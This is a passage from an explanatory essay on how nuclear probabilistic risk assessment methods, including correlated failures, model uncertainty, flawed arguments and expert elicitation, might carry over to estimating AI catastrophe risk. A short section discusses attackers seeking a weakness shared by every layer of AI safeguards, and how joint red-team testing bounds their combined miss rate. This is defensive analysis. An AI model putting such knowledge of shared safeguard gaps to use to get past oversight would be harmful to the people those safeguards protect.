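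Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If the same defense blocks either both routes or neither, the chance is 30%. Murray and colleagues' method treats alternative routes as independent, so some of its errors overstate the risk and others understate it.

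Jackson and colleagues warn against modeling every dependence. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Each correlation would be uncertain, and the added uncertainty could defeat the purpose of including it. This is a good argument against estimating every pair, but it doesn't justify ignoring dependence. In the five-step example, dividing attackers into two groups required only two more numbers and changed the answer by a factor of six.

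### Bayesian networks and a cheaper alternative

A Bayesian network represents a shared cause as a variable with arrows to everything it affects. For the five-step attack, the attacker's skill would have an arrow to each step. The network needs 11 numbers, which are the share of attackers who are skilled and, for each step, the success rates of skilled and unskilled attackers. Using one success rate per step and a correlation for every pair of steps would instead take 15 numbers. For ten steps, the network needs 21 numbers and the pairwise method needs 55.

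An analyst can also use the network to reason backward. An attacker who has completed the first three steps is 99% likely to be skilled, so the chance of completing the fourth is close to 50%. The analyst could also start from a successful attack and infer which conditions probably made it possible.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks partly because they can combine expert judgment with data. One way to do this is to treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack step at 30%, and the analyst gives this the weight of ten attempts, three of them successful. If 20 real attempts then produce two successes, the combined estimate is 5 out of 30, or 17%.

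The networks take a lot of resources to build and maintain. Jackson and colleagues note that experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand for their products. Analysts have to keep reviewing both the network's structure and its numbers. They also have no record of outcomes at the threshold of intolerable risk to check the result against.

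A simpler network takes less work but can hide dependence. In the cyber study, each step either succeeds or fails completely, so a break-in that leaves traces counts as a full success, even though the traces make defenders more likely to catch the attacker later. Any network includes only the shared causes that its analyst has thought of.

A statistical allowance can cover causes that nobody has identified, as the beta factor does for reactors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a method called a Gaussian copula to describe errors that language models share. It gives each model a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and the model makes an error when its score crosses a cutoff. In the simplest version, one number sets the correlation between all the scores. Applied to the four safeguards that each miss 5%, the method gives these results:

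| Correlation between hidden scores | Chance that all four layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 390 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Even a weak correlation makes joint failure about 30 times more likely. But estimates of the correlation based on pairs of models may be too low, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found for open-ended problems.

### Safety cases

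In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a given use, dividing the argument into separate claims and giving evidence for them. Some researchers have proposed assigning a probability to each claim and combining these into an overall level of confidence. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every claim, and that simple ways of combining claims often assume the claims are independent.

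Suppose the conclusion depends on 20 claims, each 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 82%. For that chance to reach 99%, each claim would have to be 99.95% likely. Assuming independence is fairly cautious here. The chance that all 20 are true could be as high as 99% if a single undiscovered mistake would make them all false together, and it can't be lower than 80% however the claims are related.

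Assuming that arguments are independent can overstate confidence when one serves as a backup for another. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill and that safeguards would prevent misuse even if it had the skill. With 90% confidence in each argument, the chance that at least one is right is 99% if they are independent, but it could be as low as 90% if both rely on the same faulty tests. In parts of a safety case where every claim must hold, assuming independence can instead understate confidence.

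Jackson and colleagues say that safety cases are not meant to produce numerical estimates of risk. They would have a risk model supply the numbers and use the safety case to organize them into an argument. The risk model would still have to account for dependence between failures.

### Attackers and the nuclear remedies

An attacker may search for a weakness shared by every layer of safeguards and tell others after finding it, whereas a flood doesn't search a power plant for the room where the backup cables meet. Suppose that 1% of attackers know of such a weakness, and that each makes ten times as many attempts as each of the others. They then account for about 9% of all attempts. The rate at which all the layers fail together depends on what attackers have learned as well as on the safeguards, so a rate measured last month may already be too low. Developers have one advantage over reactor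 operators because they can repair a model on their own servers for every user at once.

Joint testing carries over well from reactors to AI safeguards, since testers can attack the complete system instead of one layer at a time. If 1% of dangerous requests get past all four layers, 300 representative attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 6 in a million would take about 480,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers.

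An analyst can also easily calculate bounds on the chance that all four layers miss a request. If a miss by one layer never makes a miss by another less likely, the chance is between one in 160,000 and one in 20. That range is too wide to guide many decisions. The analyst can raise the lower bound by rejecting complete independence, as Lewis and colleagues did for control rods, but needs evidence to decide by how much.

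A regulator could also cap the reliability a developer may claim, as British nuclear regulators do, but there is little basis yet for choosing the cap. For layers that each miss 5% of attacks, the beta factor of 0.17 from the Colombian law test would set the lowest combined miss rate a developer could claim at just under 1%. This is only a rough guide, because the test measured models answering legal questions rather than safeguards facing attacks.

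Estimating a beta factor for AI safeguards would require records like those the NRC collects from the nuclear plants it regulates. Existing AI incident records are seldom detailed enough. To start a more useful record, a developer could check which other layers would have caught each dangerous request that one layer misses.

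## Errors in the model and accidents left out of it

A beta factor corrects for one known mistake, the assumption that failures are independent. An analyst can also choose the wrong formula for how equipment fails, or leave out a kind of accident altogether, and neither mistake has a standard correction. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the NRC published for its staff and for reactor owners, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

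- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers fed into the model, such as how often a pump fails.
- Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model's structure and assumptions are right. It arises where analysts could represent part of a plant in several ways and none is clearly the best.
- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to carry through to the final result, because an analyst can use a Monte Carlo simulation like the one in the cyber study. The main mistake to avoid is treating errors in two estimates as independent when both estimates come from the same records. If a plant has two valves of the same type, and the industry's records understate how often that type fails, both estimates will be too low, even if the valves fail independently. A simulation that draws a separate failure probability for each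 valve will therefore understate the mean probability that both fail. Using the same draw for both makes that mean 1.6 times as high with an error factor of 3, and seven times as high with an error factor of 10. Most software for reactor analysis can do this.

Model uncertainty is harder to handle because a different model can change the fault tree itself. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps that each fail 1% of the time, and engineers disagree about whether one pump can cool the core alone. If one pump is enough, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, which has a probability of 0.0001 if the failures are independent. If the core needs both pumps, the probability is about 0.02, roughly 200 times higher. Better data on how often the pumps fail would not settle which figure is right.

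Analysts usually pick one model and check how much the answer changes under another. They can instead weight the models by how likely each is to be correct. An engineer who is 80% sure that one pump is enough would calculate the probability of failure as 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.004. Nearly all of that probability comes from the model the engineer thinks is probably wrong. Drouin and colleagues describe weighting as unusual, though the NRC used it in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accident risks.

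They also let an analyst adopt a consensus model, meaning one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely accepted. The analyst can then ignore the alternatives. Regulators could hardly reach decisions otherwise, but if the consensus is wrong, everyone who relies on it will be wrong in the same way.

Analysts knowingly leave some gaps in a model. A plant's analysis may omit earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and there is no agreed way to model the effects of aging or of how a company runs its plant. Analysts can often deal with a known gap by extending the model, or by calculating an upper limit to show that the missing risk is small. They can't do either for accidents nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies on layered defenses, safety margins and monitoring of plant performance to protect against those.

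### The relief valves at Browns Ferry

One widely accepted model treats a component as equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. Rasmussen's team applied this model to the relief valves at Browns Ferry. During the 1975 fire, the operators needed these valves to keep the pressure low. Seven of the eleven valves failed early, and the other four failed after about five and a half hours. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous, because the water was boiling away faster then. The team therefore wanted to know how likely an earlier failure had been. It used this formula, in which t₀ is the average time to failure:

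P(failure before time t) = 1 − exp(−t / t₀)

The team had one observation, so it set t₀ to 5.5 hours. The chance of a failure before 5.5 hours is then 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

This method gives 63% for any single observed time. If the valves had lasted two hours or two days, the team would still have calculated a 63% chance of their failing sooner. The figure comes entirely from the choice of formula.

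Lewis and colleagues explained that the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. An analyst who knew this would have asked how much air the tank held and how quickly the operators were using it. The reviewers applied the same formula to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas, and it gave the car about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

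Lewis and colleagues had a similar objection to how the team modeled repairs. The formula makes a repair more likely to finish in the first minute than in any later one, although every repair takes some minimum time. The team calculated a one in 300 chance that the fire would melt the core. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether this figure was better than other people's, because they found few truly random events in the course of the fire.

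A wider error factor on the 5.5-hour value of t₀ would not have corrected the valve calculation, because no value of t₀ can represent a tank running out of air.

### Why understated uncertainty lowers the mean

Lewis and colleagues thought that most of the study's models would not give wildly different answers from the alternatives. They accepted using a model as long as the analyst estimated the uncertainty from choosing it. Leaving that uncertainty out makes a result look too precise. It also makes the risk look too small, because the mean of a lognormal estimate rises with its error factor, from 1.6 times the median at a factor of 5 to 8.5 times at a factor of 30.

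Suppose that the inputs alone give an error factor of 5, and that the choice of models adds an independent error factor of 10. The two combine like this:

ln(EF)² = ln(5)² + ln(10)²

The combined error factor is about 17, and the mean is 4.3 times the median. An analyst who ignored the choice of models would report a mean too low by a factor of 2.7, even if the median were right.

A mean that depends on a large error factor is fragile, though. With an error factor of 30, the highest 15% of possible frequencies account for 85% of the mean, and analysts usually have the least evidence about those values.

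### What the Reactor Safety Study might have missed

An error factor for the listed accidents doesn't cover an accident missing from the list. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no analysis can include every possible accident. They argued that the important question was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

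The reviewers disagreed about whether Rasmussen's team had met this standard. Some thought the missing accidents might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Analysts had recalculated several accident sequences since 1975, and nobody had found a new one that doubled or tripled the total. The operating record was also somewhat reassuring. The study's core melt frequency was less than 100 times below the limit that experience could confirm. If the study had missed a major source of risk, accident precursors (events that complete part of the path to a severe accident) might have begun to appear. Nobody had recognized any, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire.

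The strength of this argument depends on how many precursors an accident left out of the model would produce. Suppose the accident melts a core once in 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the rate the study estimated for all core melts. If one precursor in ten leads to a melt, a precursor occurs every 200 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none in the 659 reactor-years then on record would be about 4%. But if half of the precursors lead to a melt, one occurs every 1,000 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none is 52%. The record is therefore weak evidence against an accident in which one shared cause disables most of the defenses at once.

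Von Hippel was concerned that many unlikely accident sequences, known and unknown, could add up. A thousand discarded sequences, each with a frequency of one in 10 million per reactor-year, would together have twice the frequency that the study estimated for core melts. Rasmussen's team had concluded that the known sequences it discarded added little. The other reviewers saw no reason to doubt this, but they had not checked it, and nobody could add up the frequencies of unknown sequences. Some of these reviewers also admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and later accidents did expose omissions.

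Rasmussen's team had treated fires and earthquakes as negligible. The reviewers doubted this, and they also doubted the team's treatment of accidents started by people. They did not think the Browns Ferry fire settled the matter by itself, because when a great many rare events are possible, the chance that at least one will happen can be fairly high.

They also found mistakes in the earthquake calculation. The team reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail, but it did not count how many pairs of systems there were (ten systems form 45 pairs). It then estimated the chance of a double failure by the square-root method it had used for control rods, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. Hsieh and Okrent, at UCLA, had made a more detailed calculation in 1976 that allowed for design and construction errors, and had concluded that earthquakes might contribute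 significantly to the risk.

The effect of human error was harder to judge. Data on operators' performance were weak, and an event tree can't easily represent a task that someone must finish within a few minutes. The study gave operators too little credit, but it might also have overlooked some accidents in which a human mistake would have serious consequences. Lewis and colleagues saw no easy way to weigh these two problems against each other. None of them specialized in human error. The specialists they consulted thought the estimates were well done, but nobody had reviewed them in depth.

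Later plant studies supported the doubts about fires and earthquakes. NUREG-1150 examined these hazards at Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants in the original study, and found that both contributed substantially to the core damage frequency. At Peach Bottom, the estimated frequency from fires was higher than that from pipe breaks, equipment failures and all other internal accidents combined.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

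Experts who calculate the probability of a catastrophe are really calculating it on the condition that their own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the problem in a formula, where X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Suppose also that their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the probability of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that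 it was sound.

The correction matters most for very small estimates. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the Reactor Safety Study was unsound, and that if it was, the true frequency per reactor-year was one in 1,000 for core melts and one in 100,000 for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The core melt estimate would rise by about a fifth, from one in 20,000 to one in 17,000. The estimate for the deadlier accidents would rise elevenfold, from one in 100 million to one in 9 million.

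*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. A probability that low requires more confidence in the scientific argument behind it than anyone has grounds for.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions give a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*,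 about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

They also divided the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate | theory is adequate) × P(calculation is correct)

Ord and colleagues distinguish between theory, model, and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out the paths. They prefer this division to the usual one between parameter and model uncertainty, which doesn't cover arithmetic mistakes. The Reactor Safety Study contains errors in both the model and the calculation. The relief-valve figure came from a correct calculation with an inadequate model, while the missing pairs of safety systems were a mistake in the calculation.

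Extra uncertainty could in principle lower a probability as easily as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower. Some chance of error always remains, though they don't think this makes the problem hopeless. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed.

A more serious difficulty is that the two extra numbers in the formula are themselves guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to find accurate values, but they think that even crude ones can change how people view a calculated risk. The result is very sensitive to the guess, however. This table keeps the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000:

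| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Someone who wants an alarming answer can get one by choosing the first row, without any new evidence about the catastrophe. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing a replacement estimate. Anyone who accepts the figure of one in a billion has to believe that the product of the two guesses is less than about one in a billion, and should be able to explain why.

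For reactors, the operating record limits the guess, since the true core melt frequency can't be much higher than experience allows, even if a study is badly flawed. For an AI catastrophe, the record sets only a loose limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, defends using rough numbers anyway, because decision-makers often have nothing better than imprecise and contested expert judgments, and even doing nothing is a decision they have to make.

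The same paper points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%, though a larger chance of a flaw could move it in either direction. Ord and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to a developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards and concludes that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

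### Lower bounds and competing models of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues argue that reactor methods fit AI poorly because engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended settings. An AI system can also give a wrong answer that looks right, which hides the error. Reactors and AI differ in degree here, since even the seven reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, after a year of work, could not agree whether its list of accidents was nearly complete.

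A systematic search for hazards, as in PRA for AI, can find scenarios that would otherwise be missed, but it can't show that none are missing. For this reason, one view at the workshop was that models built from scenarios, such as the nine in the cyber study, give a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator could use a lower bound to show that a system exceeds a risk threshold, but not to show that it is below the threshold. A model's total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, and some in the cyber study may be.

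Another proposal is to maintain several competing models. If one model gives a yearly disaster probability of 0.01% and another gives 2%, better inputs for either would help little until someone explained the difference. An analyst with only one model would not know there was anything to explain.

Combining the models into one number is less helpful. If the model with the higher estimate gets a weight of 10%, the average is about 0.2%, and nearly all of it comes from that model. The result depends mainly on the choice of 10% rather than 1% or 30%. The average also leaves out any disaster that none of the models include.

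### Putting a price on imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find some of the disasters that risk models leave out. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They call it the "Lucretius problem" when people judge future risks only from past experience. They aim to move events from the unimagined group into the imagined one, and then estimate how likely and how costly those events are.

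The process has three stages. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each one. Finally, decision-makers combine the estimates, and the cycle starts again. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which makes sense because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is not the best judge of how likely it is. They expect the process to calm some fears as well as raise new ones, since underwriters would give little weight to a detailed but implausible story.

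They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If a certain kind of AI disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $20 billion each time, the expected loss is $400 million a year. An underwriter needs some idea of what the disaster would look like to use even this simple model, and the written scenarios provide it.

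The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to consider a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, and the speed and direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In August, Carpenter (2026) argued in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

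Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked how much they would lose, but not how likely the attack was. An AI exercise on the same pattern would, like WASH-740, produce an estimate of the harm but no calculated probability. The government could ask underwriters for probabilities too, as *Dark Speculation* recommends, but it isn't clear that they would estimate them well, because unlike the people who set racetrack odds, they would have no past cases to learn from. Insurers' figures would also leave out harm that no policy covers, which could be most of the harm in the worst disasters.

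Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario contains five details and each has an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the full scenario is only 1/32 as likely as the general event. An underwriter who prices the exact scenario will understate the risk of the general event, and one who finds the details persuasive may overstate it. The instructions would therefore have to specify which group of similar events each scenario represents.

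A collection of scenarios is not enough to tell how many others are missing, but two teams of writers working separately could give a rough estimate. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all the scenarios that exist, there are 60 in total, and the two teams, which listed 50 between them, have missed ten. But if some disasters are hard for anyone to imagine, both teams will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total will be higher.

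## How nuclear analysts combined experts who disagreed

An analyst without failure records or a trusted model has to rely on expert judgment. The leading experts on a rare accident may disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand, but the analyst still needs an estimate to put in the fault tree.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the Reactor Safety Study could not have reached any numerical conclusions about failures without expert judgment. But their comparison with racetrack odds implied that such judgment is least reliable where nobody has any experience.

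The choice of experts matters too, and the study's advisers on radiation did not represent the full range of opinion in their field. The study assumed that half the people exposed to 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would die within 60 days if they received careful supportive treatment. Specialists gave the reviewers figures from about 400 to 600 rads. Using the lower figure would double the study's estimate of early deaths, and using the higher one would halve it.

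The advisers recommended reducing the estimated cancer risk per unit of radiation by up to a factor of five when doses were small and slow rather than large and fast. The study's upper estimate left out this reduction. But even that estimate did not allow for the view of a few specialists, who thought small doses did more harm per unit than large ones. If a panel leaves out one side of a dispute, its range will be too narrow, however carefully its members answer.

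### The expert panels of NUREG-1150

The NRC used experts much more systematically in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents. Many of the open questions were about what would happen after a reactor began to melt, such as how much the pressure in the containment building would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel. Engineers could not reproduce such an event at full scale.

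Critics had objected to how analysts collected opinions for earlier work, including the study's 1987 draft. That year, Ali Mosleh, Vicki Bier and George Apostolakis reviewed the general practice for the NRC and found that most analysts relied on their own common sense and made little use of specialists in obtaining probabilities from people. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles that the NRC adopted in response: choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting the results fully.

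This kind of structured procedure is called expert elicitation. For the final version, the panels included people from national laboratories, universities, consulting firms and industry. Panel members received training in probability, prepared their own analyses of each question and discussed them as a group. Each member then gave a probability distribution separately, which reduced the pressure to agree. For some other questions about core damage, the NRC used the project's own staff as the panel.

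The training dealt mainly with overconfidence. A trainer can ask a person for 20 ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing a particular fact from an almanac, such as the length of a river. About 18 of the ranges should contain the right answer. Most people find that far fewer do, and learn to widen their ranges.

The analysts averaged the panel members' probability distributions with equal weights. This shows disagreement that a single average probability would hide. Suppose half the panel is almost certain that molten fuel will break through the containment wall, and the other half is almost certain that it won't. The average probability is about 50%, which no member believes. The combined distribution has one peak near zero and another near 100%, so a reader can see that an experiment to settle the dispute would be valuable.

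### Arithmetic and geometric means

When experts give single numbers, the analyst has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of an accident at 10⁻⁶ and another puts it at 10⁻³:

arithmetic mean = (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

geometric mean = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

The first result is about 16 times the second, although the experts have said nothing new.

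The arithmetic mean of two experts' estimates is correct if each expert has a 50% chance of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same frequency and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In that case it gives the median frequency rather than the mean, like the square-root method for control rods, which is the same calculation.

The two rules also respond differently to an outlier, meaning an expert whose answer is far from everyone else's. This table shows two panels of five:

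| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 10⁻⁵, one at 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Four at 10⁻⁵, one at 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

One high estimate raises the arithmetic mean to about 20 times the other four experts' estimate, while one low estimate barely changes it. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the low estimate, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. The median stays the same in both cases, even if the expert who disagrees knows something the others don't.

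For a dangerous accident, the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is usually the better starting point, because it allows for the possibility that the highest estimate is right. But the result may then depend almost entirely on one expert's estimate, so the analyst needs to know why that expert disagrees with the others.

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' answers before or after multiplying them. Suppose an accident requires two steps. One expert gives each step a probability of 0.1, and the other gives each step 0.9. Averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. The second method keeps each expert's answers together, which matters because an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may be too pessimistic about both.

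### Livermore and EPRI

The choice between means and medians became a practical problem when two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there, and the historical record goes back only about 300 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had already tried to supplement the record with expert judgment. *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Bernreuter, 1980) tabulated ten experts' answers to the laboratory's questionnaire.

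In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Livermore to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains and recommended that the industry do its own study. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, covered 56 of the sites. Each group calculated how often the shaking at a site would exceed a given strength.

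Livermore asked 11 experts to draw maps of earthquake zones and estimate how often earthquakes of different sizes would occur in each zone. Five other experts provided models of how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance from an earthquake. Livermore ran its calculation for all 55 pairings of an expert from the first group with one from the second. EPRI instead organized its earthquake experts into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the models of ground shaking.

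The two studies generally agreed on the median hazard. But according to Hanks's *Imperfect science* (1997), their mean estimates for individual sites differed greatly, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more. Livermore's means were generally higher.

Differences in uncertainty can produce such a gap. If two lognormal estimates have the same median, but one has an error factor of 10 and the other an error factor of 100, the second mean is 19 times the first. The US Department of Energy, which had nuclear sites in the region, examined both studies and noted that Livermore had used more models of ground shaking, which covered a wider range of opinion (DOE 1992).

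One of Livermore's five ground-shaking experts had a large effect on its mean hazard estimates because his model predicted much stronger shaking than the others'. The experts were weighted equally, so his model had a fifth of the weight at every site, as in the first row of the table above. He later revised it. DOE considered medians more stable, and as an interim measure it raised the median hazard by a correction factor. This made the result less dependent on one expert, but the size of the correction was a judgment.

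### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, the NRC's 1994 report on the results, traced part of the problem to the way Livermore had asked about earthquake frequency. It had used a standard formula:

log N = a − bm

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. The number *a* sets the overall rate, and *b* sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Livermore had asked for *a*, *b*, and the uncertainty in each.

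A small change in *b* greatly changes the estimated frequency of large earthquakes. Suppose an expert's best estimates are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which imply a magnitude 7 earthquake once in 10,000 years. If the expert also considers *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.9 plausible, that combination implies one about every 630 years, and nearly eight times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the best estimates do. The historical record might rule out that many magnitude 4 earthquakes, but an expert who considers *a* and *b* separately could easily miss the conflict.

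In the new round, Livermore interviewed the experts in person instead of sending questionnaires. It showed them the historical record and asked directly for a median and bounds for the number of earthquakes at each of two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower.

Livermore also changed its questions about ground shaking. It held a workshop on recent research and then asked each expert how strong the shaking would be in particular cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 km away. The experts no longer had to express their views by choosing among models.

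These changes cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The new earthquake frequencies alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new estimates of ground shaking by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Livermore's results moved closer to EPRI's, but larger differences remained at sites on soil and in areas with few earthquakes.

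The revision is strong evidence that the original questions had exaggerated the experts' uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that EPRI had been right, because Livermore used many of the same experts, showed them the results their earlier answers had produced, and knew that its estimates had been far above EPRI's.

### The seismic committee's procedure

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993 to recommend a better method. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis panel. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that the differences between hazard studies often came more from how analysts had collected and combined opinions than from the earth science. The committee did not try to decide which study was correct.

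*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), the committee's shorter account, lists faults in earlier studies. Experts had spent too little time discussing the evidence face to face. Sponsors had sometimes fixed the rule for combining answers before anyone knew what the experts disagreed about. It was unclear who was responsible for the combined result, and experts often did not know whether they should defend their own models or judge everyone's.

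The committee therefore separated three roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator judges how well the evidence supports each credible model. An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person can fill different roles at different times, as long as everyone knows which one applies.

The committee also defined four levels of study, so that sponsors could match the effort to the importance and difficulty of the question:

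| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the published work and makes the evaluation itself. |
| 2 | The team also contacts experts to ask about their models and data. |
| 3 | The team also brings experts together to explain and debate their views. |
| 4 | A panel of experts makes the evaluations, and an integrator leads the discussion and combines the results. |

At Level 4, the panel members first give their own estimates and then describe what they think the wider informed community would conclude. They don't have to agree on the science. Two geologists may disagree about whether a fault is active and still agree that about a third of specialists think it is. Budnitz and colleagues considered this kind of consensus the easiest to reach and sought no other. They regarded an argument as fully understood only when the listeners, including those who rejected it, could explain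 it back to the person who had made it.

This aim also gave them a way to handle outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale would strike throughout the Northeast. On a panel of five, that view would get a weight of 20% if all experts counted equally. But if the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred held it, the integrator could give it a weight of 1%. In the example with four estimates of 10⁻⁵ and one of 10⁻³, giving the high estimate a weight of 1% would lower the mean from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

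Reducing an outlier's weight is reasonable when the expert can't support the view with evidence, which was part of the committee's definition of an outlier. But a panel may also dismiss an unpopular view that is correct, so the integrator has to record the reasons for the weight for reviewers to challenge. Budnitz and colleagues recommended that reviewers follow a complex study as it progresses, because problems in the procedure are hard to detect or correct at the end.

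The committee hoped that integrators could usually give panel members equal weights. This is justified if the members are equally credible and well informed, and are either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Since experts in one field are rarely independent, the committee tried to make them equally dependent by having them share data and discuss each other's reasoning. This sharing makes equal weighting fairer, but it also makes agreement less informative, because experts who have studied the same flawed data may all make the same mistake.

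The full procedure is expensive. Budnitz and colleagues mentioned sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* observed that much, if not most, of the work would go into handling uncertainty. The NRC updated its guidance in 2012 and 2018, changing the aim from representing the views of the informed community to representing the range of technically defensible interpretations. Analysts could then focus on the evidence for each view instead of estimating how many people held it.

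The committee had wanted results that would remain stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. However, an early trial of the procedure at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee gave a higher hazard than Livermore's revised estimate, according to the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*. NRC staff began a wider review in 2005 after estimates for other eastern sites rose. In March 2012, the agency asked every American plant to reassess its earthquake hazard.

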